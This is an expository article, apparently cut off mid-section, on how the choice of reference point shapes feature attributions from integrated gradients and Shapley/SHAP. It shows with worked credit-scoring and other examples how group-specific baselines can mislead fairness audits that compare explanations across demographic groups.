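# Comparing model explanations across demographic groups with group-specific reference points

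## Feature attributions, reference points and comparisons between groups

A feature attribution is a number that an explanation method assigns to one input of a predictive model for one prediction. It measures how far that input moved the model's output from a reference point. Credit scoring is the usual example. A scoring model may combine its inputs in ways that nobody can work out from its parameters, yet regulators increasingly want lenders to explain their decisions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as examples of this demand.

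Researchers and auditors also compare attributions between demographic groups to see whether a model applies the same standard to men and women, or to applicants of different races. The result depends heavily on the reference point used to calculate the attributions.

A very small credit score is enough to show how this works:

f = w₁ × income + w₂ × years of credit history

Suppose income is measured in thousands of dollars, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 5. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has nine years of credit history scores 90 + 45 = 135 points. As Chen and colleagues point out, crediting each feature with its weight times its value, here 90 points for income and 45 for history, implicitly compares the applicant with somebody whose every feature is zero, and what zero means can be an arbitrary coding choice. In one of their examples, a model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender receives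 an attribution of 0 if the programmer codes men as 0, but −10 if the programmer codes men as 1 and adjusts the model to match, even though the man and his prediction are the same.

So the point of comparison needs choosing openly. This is the reference point, which most papers call the baseline: the input from which an explanation method measures attributions. Take as reference an applicant with an income of $40,000 and eight years of history, who scores 120. The first applicant scores 15 points more. Five extra thousand dollars at two points each account for 10 of them, and one extra year accounts for 5. For any score of this kind,

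attribution = weight × (value − reference value)

### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Most models in use have no fixed weights to plug into that formula. For example, an extra thousand dollars of income may affect the prediction a lot at a low income and hardly at all at a high one, or only affect it for people with a short credit history. Two methods extend the idea to such models, and both appear throughout the literature on comparing groups.

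The first is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for neural networks. Write x for the applicant's input and r for the reference point. The attribution to feature i is

IG_i(x; r) = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα

The method follows a straight line from the reference point to the applicant. At each step, it measures how steeply the output rises with feature i while the other features are held fixed. It then averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the difference between the applicant's value of feature i and the reference value. A computer approximates the average from a finite number of steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

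The slope at the applicant's own position can miss an input's effect because the output may have levelled off before that point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only that slope attributes nothing to the input, although the input produced the entire rise. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is one half, by the distance of 2, and so attributes the full rise of 1 to the input.

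The second method borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute to it together, and Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins, taken over all the orders in which the staff might arrive. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit. That leaves the question of what it means for a feature to stay at home, since a model needs a value in every slot. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, an absent feature simply takes the reference point's value. With d features, the attribution to feature i is then

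φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The factorials count the arrival orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can switch from their reference values to the applicant's in only two orders. If income switches first, the score in the small credit example rises from 120 to 130. If history switches first, income then raises the score from 125 to 135. Income adds 10 in both orders, so its baseline Shapley value is 10, the same answer as before. Integrated gradients also gives 10, because the slope with respect to income is 2 everywhere on the path. For a linear model, both methods reduce to weight × (value − reference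 value). Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, a study from the bank Wells Fargo, show that the methods also agree for every model that is a sum of smooth functions of single features.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule can give different attributions when features interact. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a reference point of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

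The best-known Shapley method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In common use, it averages over a background sample of many reference points instead of relying on one. This changes little for linear models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the attribution for a linear model with independent features is weight × (value − average value), so the average applicant serves as the reference point.

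### Why this output rather than that one

In the worked example, the attributions of 10 and 5 add up to the 15 points that separate the applicant from the reference. This property, called completeness, means that a prediction's attributions sum to the model's output minus the base value. The base value is the output at the reference point (here 120) or, with a background sample, the average output over that sample. The game-theory literature calls this property efficiency, and papers on SHAP call it local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable when someone uses the score as a quantity, for example to set insurance premiums from credit features.

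Completeness also means that the attributions divide up the difference between two outputs. They therefore explain one output relative to another, and changing the reference point changes the comparison. Suppose the applicant asks how they compare with a typical successful borrower, who earns $52,000, has ten years of history and scores 154. The attributions are now −14 for income and −5 for history, which sum to the 19 points by which the applicant falls short. The attribution for income has changed from +10 to −14 even though the applicant, the model and the score are the same, and both sets of attributions are correct.

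In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe that every additive method needs a reference point, whether or not its user states one. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that ordinary explanations need one too. Kumar and colleagues cite the psychological literature for the claim that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", and they read Shapley attributions as answers to why the model gave this output rather than its average one. They caution that the average may be an output that no actual person receives, which would make it an odd thing to expect.

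Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, conclude that whoever wants an explanation should choose the references deliberately. A student who receives a B+ from grading software, for example, should see a comparison with the A− papers, because a comparison with all the papers would be of little use. They tried this on a model of loan defaults trained on data from Lending Club, a US lending company. The model gave one high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. The attributions for the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were all 0.00 when the references were all applications (average score 0.14), but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the references were only accepted applications (average score 0.05). Anyone who saw only the first set of attributions would have thought these three features were irrelevant to the rejection.

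### Equal outcomes and unequal standards

Most research on fairness in machine learning looks at outcomes. A common requirement is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Let Ŷ be the model's decision, Y the true outcome and A the group. Then equalized odds demands

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

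For a lender, this means that the approval rate among applicants who would repay is the same in every group (equal true positive rates), and so is the approval rate among those who would default (equal false positive rates). A model that predicts every outcome correctly meets both conditions.

Only decisions and true outcomes enter that formula, so it does not reflect how the model reached its decisions. Suppose a lender scores one group with weights of 2 for income and 5 for history, as above, and the other with 1 and 10. An applicant from the second group with the same $45,000 and nine years scores 45 + 90 = 135, the same as the applicant from the first. The reference applicant with $40,000 and eight years scores 120 under either formula. But the attributions for the first applicant are 10 for income and 5 for history, and for the second they are 5 and 10. The difference also matters in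 practice, because a raise of $10,000 would add 20 points to the first applicant's score and only 10 to the second's.

The same thing can happen across whole groups. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the approval rates match. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call the general fault procedural bias, meaning that a model uses different reasoning for different groups solely because of their protected attributes, such as race or gender. "Reasoning" is the literature's term, and in the small credit score it means only the weights.

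Procedural fairness requires a decision process to apply the same standards to everyone. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, trace the idea to John Rawls's political philosophy and to the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 named consistency across persons as a core component of fair procedure. They also read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting a lender from judging men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history, even if approval rates are balanced.

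To test for this, an auditor needs matched pairs, each made up of two people from different groups whom the model ought to treat alike because they are similar on the features that ought to decide the case. Popoola and Sheppard match each person with the nearest real person in the other group, measuring distance on financial features only and requiring the same true outcome. They do not simply flip the entry for race or gender in an applicant's record, because other features, such as zip code, correlate with group membership, and the flipped record may have a combination of features that hardly occurs in the population. The auditor can then discard pairs that are farther apart than a chosen threshold. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, also pair each person with the most similar one in the other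 group, and use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of SHAP explanations differ.

### Three differences between groups

Comparing explanations across groups requires distinguishing three ways the groups can differ. Their feature distributions can differ, as one group may have higher incomes or longer credit histories on average. The model can also weight features differently by group, so that the same income has a different effect. Finally, the groups can have different outcomes, such as approval rates or error rates.

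Fairness in the data, the model's procedure or its outcomes does not guarantee fairness in the other two. A group-blind model, which applies one formula to everyone and does not take group membership as an input, will still approve more people from the richer group if it rewards income. The lender with two sets of weights showed the reverse, giving both groups equal scores while weighting their inputs differently. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, unbiased data and a procedurally fair model together produced fair outcomes. Bias in either one produced unfair outcomes, and the model's procedure had the stronger influence. When both were biased, the effects could add up or cancel out, so a model with an unfair procedure, trained on biased data, could pass a test of outcomes.

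A feature attribution, weight × (value − reference value), depends on the reference value as well as the weight, so an auditor who uses attributions to isolate the weights must choose a reference. Each group's own average is a natural candidate. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, use averages of this kind and say the resulting attribution shows which features distinguish an individual from a typical member of the group with the same outcome. This is sensible for one person, but problems arise when an auditor computes two people's attributions from different averages and subtracts one from the other.

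When each group has its own reference point, the gap between the groups' attributions mixes differences in their data with differences in how the model weighs the same facts. Part of the gap, the baseline term, exists only because the reference points differ. The problem is to separate these parts and determine when what remains is evidence of discrimination.

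## The income example and the extra term it contains

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard use two invented loan applicants to illustrate the problem. Applicant A earns $60,000 and belongs to a group whose average income is $50,000. Applicant B, who is matched with A from the other group, earns $62,000, and that group's average is $55,000. The model gives income the same weight for both. If, for simplicity, it gives one point per thousand dollars, an income of $60,000 is worth 60 points.

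When each applicant's reference point is the average of their own group, the attributions for income are

A: 60 − 50 = 10  B: 62 − 55 = 7

An auditor who expects a fair model to produce equal attributions sees a gap of 3 points in A's favour, and may conclude that the model makes more of A's income than of B's. Now measure both applicants from the average of A's group:

A: 60 − 50 = 10  B: 62 − 50 = 12

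When both are measured from the average of B's group, A receives 5 points and B receives 7. With either shared reference point, B gets 2 points more than A, one for each extra thousand dollars of income.

Popoola and Sheppard use the example to argue for a shared reference point, and then build a theorem and a fairness score on it. Two months earlier, they had preferred group averages, arguing that a single global reference may obscure each group's context.

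### Where the three points come from

Write w for the weight on income, x and x′ for the incomes of A and B, and b₀ and b₁ for the averages of their groups. With group-specific reference points, the gap between the two attributions is

w(x − b₀) − w(x′ − b₁)

Multiplying out, and putting the incomes together and the averages together, gives

gap = w(x − x′) + w(b₁ − b₀)

The part with the two incomes, w(x − x′), is the input term. It reflects a real difference between the applicants. The part with the two averages, w(b₁ − b₀), is the baseline term. Neither applicant's income appears in it. Labour economists split wage gaps between groups in a similar way. With the numbers of the example,

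3 = (60 − 62) + (55 − 50) = −2 + 5

Popoola and Sheppard write that the difference of 3 "arises entirely from the different baselines, not from discriminatory reasoning". They are right that it doesn't come from discriminatory reasoning, since the model has only one weight for income. But the different baselines contribute 5 points, and B's higher income reduces the difference by 2. The proof of their theorem correctly shows that group-specific reference points leave an extra term, equal to (b₁ − b₀) times the slope of the model's output with respect to the feature, which is 5 in the example. They call the term spurious because it depends on how the groups' data differ.

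The looser wording could mislead an auditor. Using a shared reference point changes the gap from 3 to −2, whereas it would become zero if the whole gap came from the reference points. Income therefore helps A more than B in the group-specific calculation, but B more than A in the shared one. The shared result matches the scores, since B has the higher income and the model gives higher scores for higher income.

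This reversal happens whenever one applicant earns less than the other but is further above the average of their own group. Matching makes it more likely, because an auditor picks pairs with similar incomes, which shrinks the input term and leaves the baseline term unchanged. A closer match therefore increases the share of the gap that comes from the reference points.

Collecting more pairs doesn't help either. In a linear model the baseline term is the same for every pair, so averaging over ten thousand pairs removes the chance differences in income but leaves the baseline term unchanged. A significance test would then correctly find that the gap is not due to chance, and the auditor might take this as strong evidence of unequal treatment.

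Real models have many features, and each has its own baseline term, equal to its weight times the difference between the group averages. The term is largest for features with large weights and large differences between the groups, which are also the features an auditor is likely to examine first. A feature with a weight of zero has no baseline term, however much the groups differ on it.

That last point bears on an argument in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). The paper proposes an audit that sets the features standing in for protected attributes to reference values and measures how far a candidate's score shifts. It rejects the population mean as the reference on the grounds that a decision which used no protected information could still register a shift, which "conflates group membership with biased treatment". But if a score does not depend on a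 feature, setting that feature to any value leaves the score unchanged. The mean causes trouble when the model does use the feature, because candidates from the advantaged group then register a shift too. The audit avoids this by using the advantaged group's values as the reference for every candidate, so a candidate who already has those values registers no shift.

### The missing points are in the base values

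By completeness, each applicant's score is the base value plus the attributions. With group-specific reference points, A's 60 points are a base value of 50 plus 10, and B's 62 points are a base value of 55 plus 7. So A scores 2 points less than B, and this difference has two parts:

gap in scores = gap in base values + gap in attributions
−2 = −5 + 3

The 5 points that the baseline term adds to the gap in attributions are therefore the same 5 points by which A's base value is lower than B's. A chart that shows only the attributions omits the base values.

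Reporting the base values would solve the problem for a model with one feature, but only part of it for a model with several. The difference between two base values is the total of the baseline terms, which doesn't separate income's share from credit history's. Terms of opposite sign can cancel, so two groups can have the same base value even when the comparison is wrong for every feature. To correct each attribution, a reader needs the reference points themselves.

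### Equal incomes, and unequal weights

Changing one number at a time shows how badly the group-specific comparison can fail. Suppose first that A and B both earn $60,000. The model gives each of them 60 points for income, but their attributions are 10 and 5. The input term is zero, so the whole gap comes from the baseline term. The attributions still correctly describe how each applicant compares with their own group, since A earns $10,000 more than is usual in A's group and B earns $5,000 more than is usual in B's. The model only converts those dollar differences into points.

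Now restore B's income of $62,000 and let the model discriminate. It still gives A one point per thousand dollars, but gives B 10/7 of a point, or about 1.43. With group-specific reference points, the attributions are

A: 1 × (60 − 50) = 10  B: 10/7 × (62 − 55) = 10

The audit finds no difference, although the model gives B's group 43% more points per dollar of income. With a shared reference point of 50, A receives 10 points and B receives about 17.1. Of B's extra 7.1 points, 2 come from the higher income and 5.1 from the larger weight.

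With two weights, w₀ for A's group and w₁ for B's, the identity gains a third term:

gap = w₀(x − x′) + w₀(b₁ − b₀) + (w₀ − w₁)(x′ − b₁)

In this case the terms are −2, 5 and −3. Only the −3 reflects unequal weighting, and the other two happen to offset it, so the sum is zero.

The weight of 10/7 was chosen to make the cancellation exact, but less unequal weights also narrow the gap. If the model gives B's group 1.2 points per thousand dollars, B's attribution is 8.4 and the gap is 1.6, compared with 3 when the weights are equal. As the weight for B's group rises from 1 to 10/7, the model treats the groups more unequally but looks fairer. Training the model to make the gap small would therefore push it away from equal weights.

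| Case | Group-specific reference points (50 and 55) | Gap | Shared reference point (50) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes 60 and 62, equal weights | 10 and 7 | 3 | 10 and 12 | −2 |
| Both incomes 60, equal weights | 10 and 5 | 5 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| Incomes 60 and 62, B's weight 10/7 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 10 and 17.1 | −7.1 |

### Group averages that are always zero

Audits often compare whole groups rather than pairs of individuals, for example by averaging each feature's attributions over all the women and over all the men. When the reference points are group-specific means, this comparison contains no information for a linear model.

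Chen and colleagues describe the mean as arguably a reasonable baseline for linear models, and point out that a person whose height and weight are both average then receives an attribution of zero for each. Apply that to two groups with their own means. An applicant who earns $50,000 in A's group gets zero for income, and so does an applicant who earns $55,000 in B's. The same then holds for the groups as wholes. Some members earn more than their group's mean and some earn less, and the deviations add up to zero by the definition of a mean:

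average attribution in group g = w × (b_g − b_g) = 0

This is true of every feature in both groups, whatever the weights are. A lender that used one formula for men and another for women would therefore get zero for every feature and pass.

The groups' average scores still differ. In the income example they are 50 and 55, and the full 5-point gap is now in the base values. The best-known statement of the linear formula makes this easy to miss. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* gives the attribution as weight × (value − mean) and the base value as the model's constant, the number added to everybody's score. But with these attributions, the base value must be the average score, which is the constant plus the sum of the weighted means, for the total to equal the model's score. The paper's base value is therefore correct only when the weighted means sum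 to zero, as they do for features centred beforehand. A reader who took the constant for the base value would think it was the same for both groups.

The SHAP software library has a function for this comparison, group_difference. It takes a table of attributions and a list of each person's group, and plots the difference between the groups' average attributions. It does not take the reference points as input. If an auditor had computed the attributions separately for each group, the plotted differences would all be zero for any linear model.

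The same chart is informative when the groups share a reference point. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP library, uses it to divide the gap between women's and men's average scores among the features. The tutorial simulates 10,000 borrowers whose true risk of default does not depend on sex, and trains a model on their job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. In one scenario, the simulation understates women's incomes by random amounts of up to $30,000. The model then predicts a higher risk for women, and the chart correctly shows that most of this difference comes from reported income.

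The tutorial explains that the bars add up to the gap in scores because SHAP values sum to the model's output. Strictly, they sum to the output minus the base value, so the bars add up only if both groups have the same base value. The tutorial's code meets this condition by drawing one background sample of 100 people from women and men together. If it had used a sample of women to explain the women and a sample of men to explain the men, the bars would have shown only sampling noise, and the chart would not have revealed the understated incomes. This is because the simulation's model is a sum of functions of single features, so each feature's attributions would average out to zero within each group, as in a linear model.

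*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) proves the adding-up property for a common kind of neural network, which turns an image into a list of internal features and scores them with a linear formula. The paper defines a feature's attribution as its weight times its value, which amounts to a shared reference point of zero. Among people with the same true outcome, a group's average score then differs from the overall average by the sum of the differences in average attribution. If each group's features were measured from that group's own mean, every term of the sum would be zero while the gap in scores stayed the same, so the equation would fail.

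Because the sum is a signed one, its terms can cancel, as in the model that Ferrara describes. Özbulak and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio,

C = 1 − |gap in scores| / sum of |gaps in attributions|

which is 1 when the gaps cancel completely and 0 when they all point the same way. They trained 960 models to detect skin cancer or glaucoma in medical images. Among the models they selected for similar accuracy and small differences in error rates, those trained only to equalise errors had ratios between 0.63 and 0.83. Adding a penalty on the attribution gaps brought the ratios down to between 0.29 and 0.46.

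With a shared reference point, group averages can show differences that the scores hide, but they don't measure whether the model weights features differently for each group. In the network of Özbulak and colleagues, the linear formula uses the same weights for everyone, so a gap in average attribution is a weight times the gap in the average value of an internal feature. In the income example, the groups' average attributions for income differ by 5 points because their average incomes differ by $5,000. The SHAP tutorial similarly warns that the chart would look the same if women in the simulation really earned less and nobody had misreported anything, so the explanation alone can't distinguish a real income difference from misreporting.

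### Importance rankings and the spread of incomes

Positive and negative attributions cancel in an average, so most people who rank features take absolute values first. SHAP's *bar plot* page defines a feature's global importance as the mean absolute value of its attributions, and shows how to plot this separately for men and women. A longer bar for women seems to mean that the model relies more on that feature for women than for men.

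For a linear model with group-specific means, the length of the bar is

importance in group g = |w| × average distance of the group's members from their mean

The average is no longer zero, but it now measures how spread out the group is. Suppose half of A's group earns $42,000 and the other half earns $58,000. The mean is $50,000, as before, and everyone is $8,000 away from it. In B's group, half earn $43,000 and half earn $67,000, so the mean is $55,000 and everyone is $12,000 away from it. With a weight of one point per thousand dollars in both groups, the importance of income is 8 in A's group and 12 in B's. Income looks 50% more important for B's group, although the model adds the same number of points per dollar for everyone.

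The difference can change how features rank. If each year of credit history adds 5 points, and people in both groups are on average two years from their group's mean, history has an importance of 10 in each group. It then ranks above income in A's group and below it in B's. An auditor would report that the model scores A's group mainly on credit history and B's mainly on income. That is very close to the conduct that Popoola and Sheppard describe as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even though the model applies the same formula to everyone.

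The opposite error is also possible, because bars of the same length can hide unequal weights. If the model gave B's group only two thirds of a point per thousand dollars, income would have an importance of 8 in both groups.

A shared reference point fixed the comparison of pairs with equal weights, but it does not fix this one. Measured from $50,000, the members of A's group are still $8,000 away. In B's group, those who earn $43,000 are $7,000 away and those who earn $67,000 are $17,000 away, so the average is again $12,000. Both averages stay the same for any reference point between $43,000 and $58,000. A reference point far outside the data does change them. Measured from zero, the importances are 50 and 55, which are the groups' average incomes in thousands of dollars, so the bars no longer measure spread. In general, the importance is |w| times the average distance of the group's members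 from the reference point, so comparing two importances amounts to comparing weights only if the average distances are equal.

A similar problem arises with features that are either present or absent, such as a medical diagnosis. If 10% of a group have the diagnosis, the group's mean is 0.1. One person in ten is 0.9 away from that mean and the others are 0.1 away, so the average distance is 0.18. If 20% have the diagnosis, the average distance is 0.32. In a linear model with one weight for everyone, the diagnosis would therefore appear almost 1.8 times as important in the group where it is twice as common.

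Medical researchers compare importances in this way. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease in diverse electronic health records*, built a model to find patients at UCLA Health who probably have undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease. To check whether it relied on different features for different groups, they averaged the absolute SHAP values of the 20 most important features within each racial and ethnic group. For most features, they found no significant difference between non-Hispanic white patients and the other groups. The exceptions included cancer screening and the length of a patient's record. They also found that the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values did not differ by group, and concluded that the results reinforced the fairness of the model's predictions.

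In the linear case, neither test can establish much. Record length could differ in importance simply because one group's records vary more in length, and the features that passed could have different weights offset by different spreads. The correlation test is weaker still. In a linear model the attribution is a straight-line function of the value, so the correlation is exactly 1 for any positive weight and −1 for any negative one. A model that counted memory loss twice as heavily for one group as for another would pass. The test can detect that a feature raises the score in one group and lowers it in the other, but not that it raises the score by different amounts.

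A different check by Tran and colleagues is better evidence. They changed only the patients' recorded race or ethnicity and measured the change in the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it found. Sensitivity changed by at most 3%, compared with about 10% in some cases for the simpler models they tested. Each patient is compared with themselves, so the other features have the same distribution on both sides and cannot produce a difference.

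*Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, a study that screens for cognitive impairment from speech recordings, follows a similar procedure for sex. It groups SHAP importances by type of speech feature, aggregates them separately for men and women, and compares the results with t-tests. A t-test helps rule out differences that arise by chance in a small sample. But if women's speech really does vary more than men's on some feature, the difference in importance isn't due to chance, and a larger sample will make it more significant.

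Some researchers propose requiring the whole distribution of attributions, not just the average, to be the same in every group. In their survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard describe this criterion as equalized explainability, which they attribute to Wang and Wu. It requires a small distance between two groups' attributions, measured by how far one group's would have to move, on average, to match the other's. In the example with two incomes per group, the attributions are −8 and 8 in A's group and −12 and 12 in B's, so the distance is 4 points. With a shared reference point of 50, they are −8 and 8 in A's group and −7 and 17 in B's, and the distance rises to 5. The model has equal weights in both cases and fails a strict version of the criterion in both.

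### The same mistake with regression coefficients

Statisticians met the importance problem long before anybody explained machine-learning models. A regression coefficient is a weight, and its size depends on the units: income has a coefficient a thousand times larger in thousands of dollars than in dollars. To compare variables with different units, researchers often standardise the coefficients,

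standardised coefficient = w × (standard deviation of x / standard deviation of y)

where y is the outcome. This gives the effect of a typical difference in x, as a mean absolute attribution does, and it mixes the weight with the spread of the data in the same way. The University of Virginia Library's guide *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* calls this serious enough to be an "Achilles' torso", and traces the criticism back to the sociologist Hubert Blalock in 1961.

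Teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*, demonstrate the fault with two artificial populations. The same equations, with the same coefficients, generate the data in both. The only difference is one variable's standard deviation, which is 1 in one population and 2 in the other. The estimated ordinary coefficients are equal, but the correlations and most of the other estimates differ, so someone comparing those would wrongly conclude that the causes work differently in the two populations. For this reason, *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* (1976) advises against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations.

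Dividing each attribution by the distance between the applicant's value and the reference point gives a counterpart to the ordinary coefficient, in points per thousand dollars. In the original example this gives 10/10 = 1 for A and 7/7 = 1 for B, even with group-specific reference points. In the case where the attributions were 10 and 10, it gives 1 for A and 10/7 for B, which shows the unequal weighting. But this works because a linear model adds the same number of points for every extra thousand dollars. If an extra thousand dollars adds more points at $50,000 than at $60,000, the division gives an average rate over the incomes between the reference point and the applicant's value. Two applicants with the same income and different reference points then get different rates, even though the model treats them alike.

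## Nonlinear models, Shapley values and reference points nobody chose

An auditor who knows a linear model's weights and the two group averages can subtract the baseline term, w(b₁ − b₀). In a nonlinear model, the term can differ between pairs of applicants, and it can be nonzero even for a feature that has the same value in both reference points.

A more general formula covers these cases. Let φ(x; r) be the attribution that some method gives to income for applicant x from reference point r, where x and r now stand for whole records and not just for incomes. Pick any common reference point c, then add and subtract each applicant's attribution from c:

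φ(x; b₀) − φ(x′; b₁) = [φ(x; c) − φ(x′; c)] + [φ(x; b₀) − φ(x; c)] − [φ(x′; b₁) − φ(x′; c)]

The first bracket is the gap an auditor would find with c as the shared reference point. Each of the other two brackets is a shift, which is how much one applicant's attribution changes when the reference point moves from c to that applicant's group average. The difference between the shifts is the baseline term. The identity holds exactly for every model and every attribution method because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. In a linear model the shifts are w(c − b₀) and w(c − b₁), so c cancels and the baseline term is w(b₁ − b₀).

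As in the linear case, the features' baseline terms add up to the difference between the two base values, here f(b₁) − f(b₀). But each feature's share of this total can change with the applicants and with c.

### A score that stops rising

Suppose a score gives one point per thousand dollars up to an income of 52 and nothing beyond that. Applicants A and B, with incomes of 60 and 62, both score 52. Measured from their groups' averages of 50 and 55, their attributions for income are

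A: 52 − 50 = 2  B: 52 − 52 = 0

Income seems to help A and do nothing for B, even though they have the same score and a raise wouldn't increase either score. With a shared reference point of 50, income's Shapley value is 2 for both, and with 55 it is 0 for both.

The linear formula for the baseline term no longer works because it assumes a single slope. The slope is 0 at the applicants' own incomes, which would make the baseline term 0, but 1 at an income of $50,000, which would make the term 5. The correct value is 2, because the score rises over only the first $2,000 of the $5,000 gap between the averages. Dividing each attribution by the distance from the reference point also fails, giving A 0.2 points per $1,000 and B none.

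The baseline terms are still fairly easy to correct for when a score is a sum of functions of single features. Each feature's baseline term is the difference between its function's values at the two reference points. This term is the same for every pair of applicants, and an auditor can compute it by scoring the reference applicants.

### When features interact

Now suppose the score is income multiplied by years in the current job. An extra thousand dollars then adds as many points as the applicant has years. The Shapley rule and integrated gradients both use the average of the applicant's years and the reference years as the weight:

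attribution for income = (income − reference income) × (years + reference years) / 2

Take two applicants who each earn $60,000 and have two years in the job, so each scores 120. Both groups have an average income of $50,000, but the average time in the job is one year in A's group and three in B's. The attributions for income are

A: 10 × (2 + 1) / 2 = 15  B: 10 × (2 + 3) / 2 = 25

The 10-point gap comes entirely from the reference values for the other feature, since the applicants are identical, the reference incomes are equal and the model does not use group membership. An auditor who checked that the groups had the same average income would wrongly rule out a baseline term for income.

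The gap also changes with the applicants' income. If both earned $70,000, the attributions would be 30 and 50, and the gap would be 20. An auditor therefore can't estimate the baseline term from one pair and subtract it from every other pair's gap.

When a model has interactions, even the comparable gap (the first bracket of the identity) depends on the choice of c. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to imitate COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use for defendants awaiting trial. Watson explained the scores of the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk twice, first using all defendants as references and then using only 356 people who were at most 33 years old, had at least one prior offence and were in the lower half by predicted risk. The gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for race was significantly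 larger with the narrower set.

Each calculation used the same references for everyone, so there was no baseline term. In a model without interactions, changing the shared references would have moved everyone's attribution by the same amount and left the gap unchanged. The larger gap therefore points to interactions between race and other features in the forest.

### Averages over many reference points

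When SHAP uses a background sample D, Merrick and Taly prove, each attribution is simply the average of those from the single reference points:

φ(x; D) = average of φ(x; r) over all reference points r in D

The identity therefore also holds with two background samples in place of b₀ and b₁. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise notes that changing the background dataset changes the quantity that the SHAP software estimates.

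Merrick and Taly's main example is a moving company that scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. In the company's data, 50% of people are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't and the other 10% are women who don't. One model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0. For a man who lifts well, the attribution for sex is 0 against each male reference, who also scores 1, and 1 against each female reference. Women make up a tenth of the sample, so the average attribution for sex is 0.10. Lifting correctly gets 0, since the model doesn't use it.

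Sex alone decides the score, but its attribution is small because few of the references are women. If men were compared only with men and women only with women, everyone's attribution for sex would be 0. The whole difference between the groups would then be in the base values, 1 for men and 0 for women.

The composition of the sample also matters when a model treats its features alike. The company's second model hires only men who lift well, so the two features are equally necessary. A man who meets both conditions still gets 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting, because 90% of the references are male and only 50% lift well.

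Reporting the average of each feature isn't enough to describe a background sample. Suppose the earlier score, which multiplies income by years in the job, is explained using two groups. Half of A's group earn $40,000 and have one year in the job, while the other half earn $60,000 and have three. In B's group, half earn $40,000 and have three years, while the other half earn $60,000 and have one. Both groups average $50,000 and two years. For an applicant with $60,000 and two years, the attribution for income averages 15 against A's group (30 against the lower earners and 0 against the higher earners) and 25 against B's group (50 and 0). There is again a gap of 10 points, although the groups have the same average on every feature.

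Real data can produce much larger differences. Merrick and Taly explained one person's low score from a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, and clustered references that gave similar attributions. Education's attribution was +0.08 against a cluster with 28% of the references, −0.47 against another with 2.1%, and −0.01 against the whole sample. If two groups contained these clusters in different proportions, using each group as the reference would produce different attributions for education for the same person.

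The zero group averages of the linear case also occur in every other model. With integrated gradients or baseline Shapley values, swapping the applicant and the reference reverses the sign of each attribution. If the whole group serves as both the people to explain and the background sample, each pair of members appears twice, with opposite signs, so the average attribution of every feature is exactly zero.

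### Conditioning on the applicant's own features

So far, the explainer has filled in absent features from the background sample without regard to the applicant. Chen and colleagues call the results marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values fill in the absent features only from people who share the applicant's values on the features that are present:

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, R_absent) over everyone in the sample
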